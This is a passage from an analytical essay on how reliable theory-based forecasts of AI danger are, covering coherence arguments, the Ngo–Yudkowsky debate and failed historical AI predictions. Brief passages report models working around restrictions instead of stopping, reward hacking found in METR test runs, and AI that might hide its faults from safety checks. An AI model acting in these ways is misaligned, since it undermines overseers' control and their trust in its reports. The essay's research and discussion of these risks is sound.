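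The choice of example also favors theory. People tell the story of Szilard and Rutherford because Szilard turned out to be right, and they have mostly forgotten the inventors and physicists whose equally bold ideas led nowhere. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the story that someone can sometimes recognize that a drastic change is coming before everyone else does. That is true, but one success can't show how often such a person is right. They also remark that people can always find plausible arguments against things that are true, but people can find equally plausible arguments for things that are false. In 1934 it would have been hard to tell that Szilard was right about the chain reaction and wrong about beryllium.

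## Whether coherence arguments deserve the confidence given to physical laws

Szilard trusted his idea of a chain reaction because it followed from physics that had already been tested. Yudkowsky's expectation that powerful AI will plan towards outcomes rests partly on coherence arguments, which link wasted resources to a failure to maximize expected utility. If these arguments were as reliable as conservation of energy, they would support confident forecasts about AI that nobody has built yet. The mathematics is sound, but critics dispute whether it applies to AI and whether anything useful would follow if it did.

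### From a money pump to a theorem

Suppose a collector prefers a watch to a camera, the camera to a violin, and the violin to the watch, and will pay $10 to swap any of them for one he prefers. He starts with the watch and $300. A dealer trades him the violin for the watch, then the camera for the violin, then the watch for the camera, charging $10 each time. The collector has his watch back but only $270, and after ten rounds he has no money left. Philosophers call this a money pump. A collector who foresaw the whole sequence might refuse the first swap, so philosophers have also designed pumps meant to work on agents who know every offer in advance.

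No set of scores could describe the collector's preferences, because the watch would have to score higher than the camera, the camera higher than the violin, and the violin higher than the watch. An agent that maximizes expected utility has such scores, called utilities. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each possible result by that result's probability and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest total.

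In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly when utilities can describe an agent's preferences. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
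- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, some set of utilities will always match its choices. If they break any one, no set will.

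Suppose the collector gives up his circular preferences and ranks the watch first, the camera second and the violin last. He is indifferent between the camera for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the watch and a 30% chance of the violin. If the watch scores 1 and the violin 0, the camera must score 0.7. If he gets the violin whenever he loses a gamble, the theorem implies that he will prefer a 60% chance of the watch (worth 0.6) to an 80% chance of the camera (worth 0.56).

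The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't address wasted resources or limit what an agent can want. Someone whose only wish is to lose at chess can satisfy all four axioms. Applying the theorem to AI therefore requires two further claims: that agents who break the axioms lose things they value, and that advanced AI will avoid such losses.

### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts as EJT, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes the first of these claims. He reviews the results people usually cite. Savage's theorem resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and neither concerns losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

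Money pumps are meant to fill this gap, but they depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose someone can't decide between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo. If they were indifferent, an extra $1,000 a year in Lisbon would make them prefer it. If they still can't decide, they have what he calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

A money pump for such a person would start with the Lisbon job at $61,000. They swap it for the Oslo job, since they don't prefer either, and later swap the Oslo job for the Lisbon job at $60,000. They have lost $1,000 a year through two swaps that each seemed acceptable. But their preferences don't require them to make both swaps. They can follow a rule of never taking anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then keep the Oslo job, because they have already given up Lisbon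 at $61,000. Thornley shows that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against its own preferences, provided the agent knows which offers are coming and its strict preferences are transitive.

The objection affects the other axioms too. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published the most careful set of money pumps in 2022, and his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. The case for continuity is also weaker because violating it need not lead to a guaranteed loss. An agent might pay one cent to avoid a 10% chance of disaster and also pay one cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. The agent could want this, even though it may look odd.

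John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, once thought that gaps in an agent's preferences could be harmless, until Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and Lorell, argues that an agent with such gaps has a reason to fill them. In its example, two people, John and David, share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. These are their scores for three of the toppings.

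| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both like pepperoni pizza more than mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. Suppose they would eat mushroom 30 times, anchovy 30 times and pepperoni 40 times over 100 dinners. They then make a contract in which John accepts ten changes from mushroom to anchovy and David accepts ten from anchovy to pepperoni. They end up with 20 mushroom pizzas, 30 anchovy and 50 pepperoni, and each is ten points better off. To keep the two kinds of change in balance, Wentworth and Lorell have the pair decide at random which vetoes to give up. Once the pair has given up enough vetoes, its choices fit a single ranking, so it acts like one agent with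 complete preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in the argument, including that John and David have to expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A more serious difficulty is that the pair did badly only because it refused every change it had no preference about. An agent following Thornley's rule could go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, and afterwards refuse to go back to mushroom. It would get the better pizza, and its preferences would still be incomplete. So the argument shows that some agents would gain by completing their preferences, but not that every competent agent must complete them. Thornley has a practical reason to care about this, since he has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI that does not resist being shut down.

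### Any behavior maximizes something

Shah raises a different problem in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Even if advanced AI does maximize expected utility, that rules out no behavior. For any agent whose behavior in every situation is known, we can define a utility function that gives one point for each action that matches that behavior and none for any other action. The agent then earns a point at every step, more than any other behavior would earn, so even a robot that only twitches can be described as maximizing expected utility.

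The collector's trades can be defended in the same way. He may want the violin at one o'clock, the camera at two and the watch at three, and think $30 is a fair price for the variety, so nobody could prove from his trades alone that he was irrational.

Shah argued only against the claim that intelligence by itself implies the pursuit of goals. He treated whether people are likely to build AI that pursues goals as a separate question. A common reply relies on how people build AI. Developers reward AI systems for results, such as a program that passes its tests. A system that valued running in circles would score badly, so training would get rid of it. This is a good reply, but it makes the forecast that AI will pursue outcomes now depend on what training does to neural networks, which people have to find out by experiment.

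Wentworth and Lorell accept part of this drawback in another post, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. They consider an agent that cares only about the state of the world at some final moment. For example, a delivery robot might care only about which of two depots it reaches by the end of the day. It can reach either depot from the bridge or the station, but it goes to the north depot from the bridge and the south depot from the station. These choices are consistent only if the robot is indifferent between the depots. If it also cares about its route, the contradiction disappears. So a coherence argument can rule out some behavior, but only after someone has specified what the agent might care about.

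### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments might describe a force pushing agents towards consistent goals, without proving that any particular agent will have such goals. An agent that wastes what it values has a reason to change, and its builders have a reason to change it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* calls this force a "coherence pressure" and says it may be too weak to matter in many cases.

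The pressure on an AI to become coherent depends on how much its incoherence harms it and how hard that incoherence is to remove. Circular preferences make an agent vulnerable to a money pump, but this does no harm unless somebody knows about the preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the right offers. Most real exploitation relies instead on methods such as lies and threats, which also work on agents that satisfy every axiom.

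Removing incoherence takes effort that developers could put into other improvements, such as teaching an AI to spot fraud. Complete consistency may also be impossible, because an agent that distinguishes very many possible situations would need an infeasible amount of computation to compare them all. An AI with circular preferences might even have a reason to keep them, because a successor without the circle would have to give up one of those preferences and would then use resources on things the original AI didn't want.

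Company boards show that incoherence can survive in a competitive environment. Suppose three directors rank plans X, Y and Z. The first prefers X to Y to Z, the second Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. In theory, someone could use this cycle to run a money pump on the board, yet companies still decide by majority vote. Either such cycles rarely do them much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

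The pressure toward coherence is probably strongest where an AI often faces the same kind of choice and is penalized for its mistakes, as in trading. Elsewhere, large inconsistencies could last a long time. A forecaster who accepts Grace's claim knows which way AI systems will tend to change, but has to measure them to learn how fast.

### Ngo's request for predictions

In his September 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo asked for successful predictions that people had made with expected utility theory. He said that a theory that supports strong claims about things nobody can check yet ought to reveal something about things people can check.

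Yudkowsky answered that such predictions were rare because people had already made shallower versions of them. The theory predicts that people want some things more than others, consider some possibilities more likely than others, and combine the two when they act. He thought this should count in the theory's favor even though everyone already knew it. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Critics dismiss that prediction as common sense, but creatures with a different origin might have enjoyed rolling down hills instead. His favorite evidence was the Apollo program, an example of his argument from human evolution.

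Ngo agreed that a theory gets credit for fitting known facts. But he said that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and that advance predictions are about the only reliable protection. He expected deep theories to prove useful in unexpected places, and gave the example of probability theory and its central limit theorem (averages of many independent random quantities tend to follow a bell curve). Yudkowsky replied that by this standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which he thought would be too easy. He added that there were only two known examples of general optimizers, natural selection and humans, and that people who refused to reason from these would end up relying on some other theory without saying so.

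Yudkowsky claimed less certainty about AI than about physics. "If this was a matter of thermodynamics, I wouldn't even be talking like this," he said. He would have told Ngo that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. With AI, he would say how things looked to him and stay alert for surprises. He thought this was a normal way to reason, since good political forecasters reason well without a formal theory.

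Yudkowsky is right that old evidence can support a theory, as long as rival theories made it less likely. But if the theory's supporters would have found a way to explain the opposite result too, the evidence doesn't support the theory. Ngo's request was a way to check for this.

The Apollo program also supports less of the theory than Yudkowsky suggests. It shows that selection for one purpose can produce creatures that plan well for others, but people regularly break the axioms. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of people preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances were divided by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Holding both preferences violates the independence axiom. People therefore reached the moon without satisfying the axioms, which suggests that an AI could also be very capable without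 doing so.

Yudkowsky did make one prediction in advance, that a large neural network trained until it solves many new kinds of problems will tend to assign weights to outcomes and to the paths that might lead to them. He predicted that the network will then divide limited resources among competing plans using roughly the product of these weights.

In the discussion that followed, Wentworth proposed another test, involving bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one substance into another and back again, which helps it cope with changing surroundings. Doing both at once would waste energy, much as the collector wastes money buying back his own watch. Wentworth predicted that, at any given time, researchers could assign a value to every substance in the cell so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose substance A is worth 4, substance B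 is worth 6, and the energy needed to turn A into B is worth 1. The cell should turn A into B, gaining 1, and should not turn B back into A, losing 2.

Wentworth made this prediction without having seen any results that tested it. He expected some exceptions, mainly where a cell spends energy on something useful that biologists don't yet understand. If they investigated an exception and found no such purpose, he said, it would count heavily against the theory. Biochemists already know of loops like the one he described, which they call futile cycles, and some organisms seem to use them to produce heat. The test is worth doing, but a success would reveal little about AI, because natural selection has had billions of years to make bacteria efficient and a cell can avoid wasting energy without making plans.

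### What makes a conservation law reliable

One reader of the exchange defended the comparison with thermodynamics, arguing that a person who understands where the laws of physics come from can no longer imagine them failing in a universe like ours. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved that if the laws of physics stay the same over time, energy is conserved. If gravity were 1% weaker on Sundays, for example, someone could lift a 100-kilogram weight by ten meters on Sunday, using about 9,700 joules, and get 9,800 back by lowering it on Monday. Repeating this every week would be a money pump for energy. The reader concluded that critics of such a theory should look for a flaw in its derivation instead of asking for a record of predictions.

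Confidence in a derived conclusion is reasonable when the premises are secure. Physicists, for example, have tested whether the laws of nature change over time and found no sign that they do. Coherence arguments are also validly derived, but their premises are disputed, including the premises that an AI will have complete preferences and care mainly about outcomes. Ngo replied that someone who accepts a deep theory without compelling evidence would also have to accept deep theories connecting AGI to capitalism or symbolic logic.

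People can draw false conclusions even from a law of physics if they apply it to the wrong case. During the same discussion, one participant said that no engine can be more efficient than a Carnot engine, the theoretical ideal, and another pointed out that this is true only of heat engines. A heat engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat it takes in into work. An electric motor can turn more than 90% of its electricity into work, because the Carnot limit doesn't apply to it. Likewise, anyone who applies coherence arguments to AI has to show that AI is the kind of thing those arguments describe.

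| | Conservation of energy | Coherence arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Follows if the laws of physics don't change over time, which physicists have tested | Follow from axioms that an AI may or may not satisfy |
| Measured quantity | Energy, which people can measure in several independent ways | Utility, which observers infer from the choices they want to explain |
| Attempts to break it | Inventors have tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, and failed | People routinely break the axioms and still achieve a great deal |

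Early in the twentieth century, physicists found that when certain atoms decayed, the electrons they gave off carried away less energy than the atoms had lost, which seemed to violate conservation of energy. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy might not be conserved, but in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle was carrying the rest. Physicists detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Pauli's suggestion resembles Wentworth's plan to look for a hidden purpose whenever a cell seems to waste energy. But Pauli could calculate how much energy was missing, and other people found the particle by a separate method. Someone who explains an agent's seemingly incoherent behavior by giving it an unusual utility function has no such check unless the function also predicts what the agent will do next.

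### Experiments on AI models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested something close to Yudkowsky's advance prediction. They asked language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then fitted utilities to the choices. If a model chose at random, its preferences among any three outcomes would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) a quarter of the time. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle was below 1%. Utilities also fit the choices of more capable models better, and these models valued gambles more nearly as expected utility theory requires. In more open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest estimated utility a little over 60% of the time.

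These results support Grace's claim of a pressure towards coherence, and they are evidence for Yudkowsky's view because the trend could have gone the other way. They don't show that avoiding losses was the cause, since the models weren't penalized for inconsistent answers. The models may instead have learned a consistent set of opinions from their training text. Because each question required a choice, the answers can't show whether a model was indifferent between two outcomes or had one of Thornley's gaps. To find out, researchers would have to make one outcome slightly better and see whether that settled the choice.

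Other researchers expect more intelligent systems to be less coherent. An early post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, compared animals, people, organizations and AI models, and found that the smarter ones tended to be less coherent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measured this in language models by giving them the same tasks many times. It defined incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance (scatter between attempts) rather than bias (the same mistake every time). The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their mistakes became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent.

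This need not contradict the first result, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a model's error consists of 3 units of bias and 1 of variance, so its incoherence is 25%. If further training cuts the bias to 1 and leaves the variance unchanged, the total error halves while incoherence rises to 50%. The model is then better at its task and no more erratic. The finding is therefore weak evidence against the axioms, but better evidence against the idea of an AI that fails by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, because such failures would appear as bias.

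AI developers have also reported evidence about their models' goals. The models sometimes take unintended actions, and in some cases work around a restriction instead of stopping. In 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that his theory predicts similar behavior in people, who will look for another way to make money if a regulation stops them. The reported cases fit this prediction and are hard to explain if models only follow fixed habits. But these reports leave out the times a model met a restriction and stopped, so they can't show how often models work around one. A model could also find a way around an obstacle without having complete preferences or any goal that outlasts the task.

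A stricter experiment would make AI agents lose money if their preferences were incoherent. Researchers could give the agents a budget, let them trade over long periods, and include offers designed to exploit circles and gaps in their preferences. If the circles and gaps disappeared as further training made the agents more capable, even in kinds of trades they had never met in training, Yudkowsky's theory would gain a good deal of support. It would gain more if developers tried to preserve the gaps, as Thornley proposes, and failed. If very capable agents kept their gaps and lost nothing by it, completeness would no longer be a safe assumption about advanced AI. For the pursuit of goals, it would be useful to measure how often models stop when a restriction blocks them, and whether that share falls as they become more capable, even though developers train them to stop.

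## Theory-driven predictions about AI that failed

Researchers have drawn predictions about AI from general theories since the 1950s, and many of those predictions have since turned out right or wrong, though nobody has yet tested coherence arguments decisively on AI. Leaders of the field made some of the best-known failed predictions while reasoning from sound results.

### A ten-year forecast that took forty

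In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon said they had the elements of a theory of heuristic problem solving. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that narrows a search without guaranteeing an answer, such as considering only checks and captures in chess. Simon and Newell thought that people use heuristics on problems that no known procedure can solve, and that any large, fast computer could do the same. One of their programs had discovered proofs in logic. Other people's programs played checkers fairly well, designed small electric motors and composed music, though Simon admitted that there were still very few successful examples.

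In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics admired. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the lecture at length and notes that IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, thirty years late. A program settled a sixty-year-old question in algebra in 1996. The theorem in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is clearly important, since mathematicians had been trying for about 90 years to find out whether smooth fluid motion can break down.

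The theory gave a reason to think that machines could do these things, but no way to calculate how much searching each would take. Alex Bernstein's chess program of the late 1950s examined about six positions a second, and Deep Blue examined about 200 million, a difference of 25 doublings. Nobody found heuristics good enough to make up for that difference by the deadline.

Simon never conceded that his predictions had failed. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is a fair description of his predictions about what machines would eventually do, but he had also given a date, and anyone who had planned around it would have been badly misled.

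### Proofs that machines would fail

Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such devices can't perform some simple tasks. One is answering yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both are off, the total is zero and the answer must be no, so the threshold must be zero or higher. Each input's weight must exceed the threshold on its own, so the two weights together also exceed it, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

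A second layer removes the difficulty. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third subtracts the second signal from the first. Minsky and Papert knew this, but they doubted that anyone would find a good way to train networks with several layers, a doubt they presented as an intuition. The theorems in their 1969 book are still true, but many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train the extra layers, and today's language models are networks with many layers.

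James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He stressed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on a typical turn, so looking ahead five moves for each side means considering 35¹⁰ sequences, or nearly three quadrillion. Lighthill concluded that general methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones, and that useful programs would need detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject. British funding for AI fell sharply after his report.

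Lighthill's arithmetic applies to a program that examines every line of play. Alpha-beta pruning, already known in 1973, skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, and at best it reduces 35¹⁰ to about 35⁵, or 53 million. AlphaGo narrowed the search much further by using neural networks to pick out promising moves. Against Fan Hui it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, although Go offers far more legal moves than chess. Lighthill was right that a search needs knowledge to guide it, but he expected people to supply that knowledge, whereas AlphaGo acquired it through training.

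The expectation that large networks would overfit lasted longer. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through any ten points and swing wildly between them, so statisticians warned against models with more parameters than data points. Learning theorists made the warning precise with upper bounds on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. In a simplified version, the bound is about the square root of the ratio of parameters to training examples.

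In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on 50,000 labeled pictures. A simplified theoretical bound allows a gap of up to 570 percentage points between the network's accuracy on those pictures and its accuracy on new ones, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100. Without any of the usual precautions against overfitting, the network classified about 86% of new pictures correctly. When the researchers gave the training pictures random labels, the same kind of network memorized nearly all of them. It could have memorized the real labels too, but it learned something that carried over to new pictures. A theory based only on how much a network could memorize can't explain why.

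In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern called double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises to a peak around the size at which it can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. A common explanation is that a model at the peak can fit the data only with a contorted solution, while a larger one has many solutions available and training tends to find a smooth one. The bounds from statistical learning theory limit how bad the worst solution could be, but people had treated them as predictions of the solution that training would find.

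### Do errors in generated text compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, made a similar argument about language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, called these models "doomed". If each token has a probability *e* of leading away from every correct answer, then for an answer of *n* tokens:

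P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun wrote that this was not fixable "without a major redesign", and he was still presenting the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

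The formula is correct if the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). In a 2024 interview, LeCun acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

The error rate probably varies from token to token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong et al., 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If 90 tokens in a thousand each carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry almost none, the whole text has a 40% chance of being correct. Under LeCun's formula, which applies the 1% risk to every token, the chance is 1 in 23,000. The paper assembles this account from other researchers' findings and does not fit it to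 a single dataset.

The error rate can also change as a task goes on. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect at the first step, but the best of those tested this way fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, so LeCun's formula was too optimistic for them. But "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

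Systems can also correct errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. Using fairly small models, it completed the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. For each move, the system queried a model repeatedly until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time, always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, and answers independently each time. With a three-vote lead, a wrong move wins about once in 970,000 moves, so the whole run succeeds 34% of the time. With a four-vote lead, it succeeds 99% of the time. The researchers had divided the task into single moves in advance, which is much harder to do for most real work.

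Even if all three assumptions held, the formula would not justify LeCun's pessimism. Sinha and colleagues used it to calculate the longest task a model can complete half the time. A model that is right 99% of the time per step can complete 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can complete 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times longer. The formula supports pessimism if *e* stays constant and optimism if *e* keeps falling, but it can't be used to predict whether *e* will fall.

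Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task. Success declined exponentially with task length, much as LeCun's formula implies, but the length at which agents succeeded half the time was doubling every seven months. A constant failure rate also implies that an agent's limit at 80% reliability should be about a third of its limit at 50%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limit was 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter.

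In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis that AI agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which every model's failure rate per minute fell as tasks got longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that curves of success against task length can't show how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose agents succeed half the time on 10-minute tasks of a hard kind and on 1,000-minute tasks of an easy kind, with a constant failure rate per minute for each kind. If half the tasks of every length are hard, overall success falls from 75% at 10 minutes to 52% at 40, then only to 47% at 80. The failure rate seems to decline because agents already fail nearly all the hard tasks at 40 minutes. Running the same tasks repeatedly can help separate a real decline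 from a mix of task difficulties, but Zhao's results from METR's repeated runs depend on which data release is used and on assumptions that can't be checked from the data.

Repeated runs show that failures depend partly on the task, not only on chance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed on another third. If every run were an independent coin toss, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. These horizons refer to human working time, so they don't show how long an agent can run.

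The Navier–Stokes proof is a better example of a long run. About 10,000 agents produced it in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), and OpenAI published a version that a computer can check line by line. Such a checker lets a system discard faulty steps, a possibility LeCun's formula leaves out. If he argued that adding checkers and teams of agents amounts to a major redesign, he would be conceding that his formula describes a model working alone and without correction, and few people now use models that way for long tasks.

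### What both sides missed in 2008

In their 2008 debate, neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson predicted that developers would get broad abilities by training large networks with far more computing power. Hanson's theory that AI would consist of many separate tools suggested otherwise. He also expected that no single project would outrun the rest of the world, and that prediction has held up better.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the episode in 2021, Yudkowsky denied that his argument about self-improvement had been refuted. He said it might be correct about its own subject, but other things were also true and happened first. He related his mistake to what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure, which holds that projects usually fail at a dull early stage rather than at the exciting one people imagine. For example, a start-up may worry about serving a million users and then fail because it can't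 hire programmers. Yudkowsky had focused on the strongest argument against Hanson and overlooked the more boring possibility that Hanson was wrong because someone could simply use 10,000 specialized chips and get results.

Yudkowsky distinguished a wrong argument about the right subject from a correct argument about the wrong subject, because people should learn different lessons from them. Ngo replied that a forecast also assumes, without saying so, that nothing else will make the theory much less relevant. If that assumption is false, a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect one. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should learn to state such assumptions.

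Ngo is right that the forecast failed, and Yudkowsky is right that the theory may still matter later. Suppose an engineer correctly calculates that winter ice will bring down a bridge, but a flood washes it away in October. The calculation would still apply to a replacement bridge, but anyone who relied on it would have felt safe until winter. Yudkowsky said he had always meant self-improvement as the way an already capable AI would go much further, and AI has since begun to speed up AI research. In his recorded exchange with Christiano, he also said that gradient descent had only opened an "alternate avenue" to some abilities.

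Ngo then applied the lesson to Yudkowsky's newer argument, about AI that plans towards outcomes. He argued that someone told in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to AGI, and that if another revolution may come before AGI, people should be less confident about planning too. Yudkowsky thought another revolution quite possible, but compared counting on one that happened to remove the danger to expecting to win a lottery because the first ball matched. This answers people who count on being rescued, but it doesn't refute Ngo's weaker conclusion that an unknown revolution should reduce confidence in any one theory of how things will go.

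### Which kind of failure matters most

These predictions failed in different ways, and people would have needed different checks to catch the mistakes in time.

| What went wrong | Predictions | What might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The theory was false | Hanson's, that AI would consist of many separate tools | Training one system on many tasks |
| The theorem was true, but an assumption did not hold | Perceptrons, overfitting, compounding errors | Testing each assumption by experiment |
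| The theory was right, but about another process | Lighthill's, and Yudkowsky's in 2008 | Asking how else the result could come about |
| The direction was right, but the timing was wrong | Simon and Newell's | Measuring the rate of progress |

Some cases fit more than one row. LeCun's formula, for example, also describes a process that differs from the one developers now use.

If theories of AI catastrophe are wrong only about timing, the danger is postponed. A false assumption could mean that the predicted danger does not exist, but researchers can look for one, as Thornley did with completeness. A theory about the wrong process is harder to catch because checking its reasoning will not reveal the problem. Yudkowsky's argument about planning could be valid and still not matter if developers reach very powerful AI by a route that never produces that kind of planner. This failure would probably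 matter most, but it would not guarantee safety, since the actual route might be dangerous for reasons nobody has studied.

Minsky and Papert, Lighthill, the learning theorists and LeCun all pointed to barriers, and developers needed to find only one way around each. Theories of catastrophe usually predict that AI will overcome the remaining barriers to becoming very powerful, but that current methods can't make it safe. The second prediction is also a claim about a barrier, so these cases are a small reason to doubt it. But researchers could tell immediately when a chess program lost or a network misread a picture, while they might not be able to tell that a safety method had failed if the AI had learned to hide its faults.

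### Theories that got it right

Another argument in LeCun's slides has predicted results well. He pointed out that a language model does a constant amount of computation for each token, which limits what it can work out before answering. Models should therefore fail at problems with many successive steps unless they can write out intermediate results. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps of their task when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its thinking version, managed over 100. The compounding argument implied the opposite effect, that the extra text would make R1 less reliable, and only an experiment could show which effect was stronger.

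In the 1950s John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by duplicating them and taking majority votes, as long as the parts did not fail too often or at the same time. Meyerson and colleagues applied the same principle to language models, and their formula correctly implied that a small lead in votes would be enough for a million steps.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. AI researchers inferred that a system trained to get a high score would exploit any difference between the score and what its designers wanted. This now happens often enough that METR uses software to search its test runs for "reward hacks" and has several people review the suspicious runs. Goodhart's observation didn't indicate how common the problem would be.

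Nobody can calculate from such cases how often theories fail. People retell Simon's forecast because it missed so badly, while successful theories enter textbooks and few people remember that they were once predictions. Nobody has counted how many predictions theorists have made, so six failures could be 60% of the total or 3%. The failure rate would also depend on the date, since all of Simon's forecasts about machines had failed in 1967 but the one about chess had come true by 1997. Even a reliable failure rate would not show that trend extrapolation is better unless someone had used extrapolation to answer the same questions. In 1957 there was hardly a trend in computer chess to extrapolate, because only a few programs could play at all.

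## Whether trends break at the changes that matter most

In a regime change, the process that generates a trend changes, so the trend's past rate no longer applies. For example, someone who has driven the same route to work for five years can predict tomorrow's travel time to within a few minutes. If the city closes a bridge on that route, the past travel times become useless for prediction, because the bridge was open for all of them.

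Critics of extrapolation accept that it works while the process behind a trend stays the same, but they argue that the event people fear from AI is a change in that process. Nearly every chart of AI progress covers a period when people did most of the research, so it provides little evidence about a period when AI does it. The hindcasts of technology costs don't resolve this objection, because few of those technologies went through so large a change.

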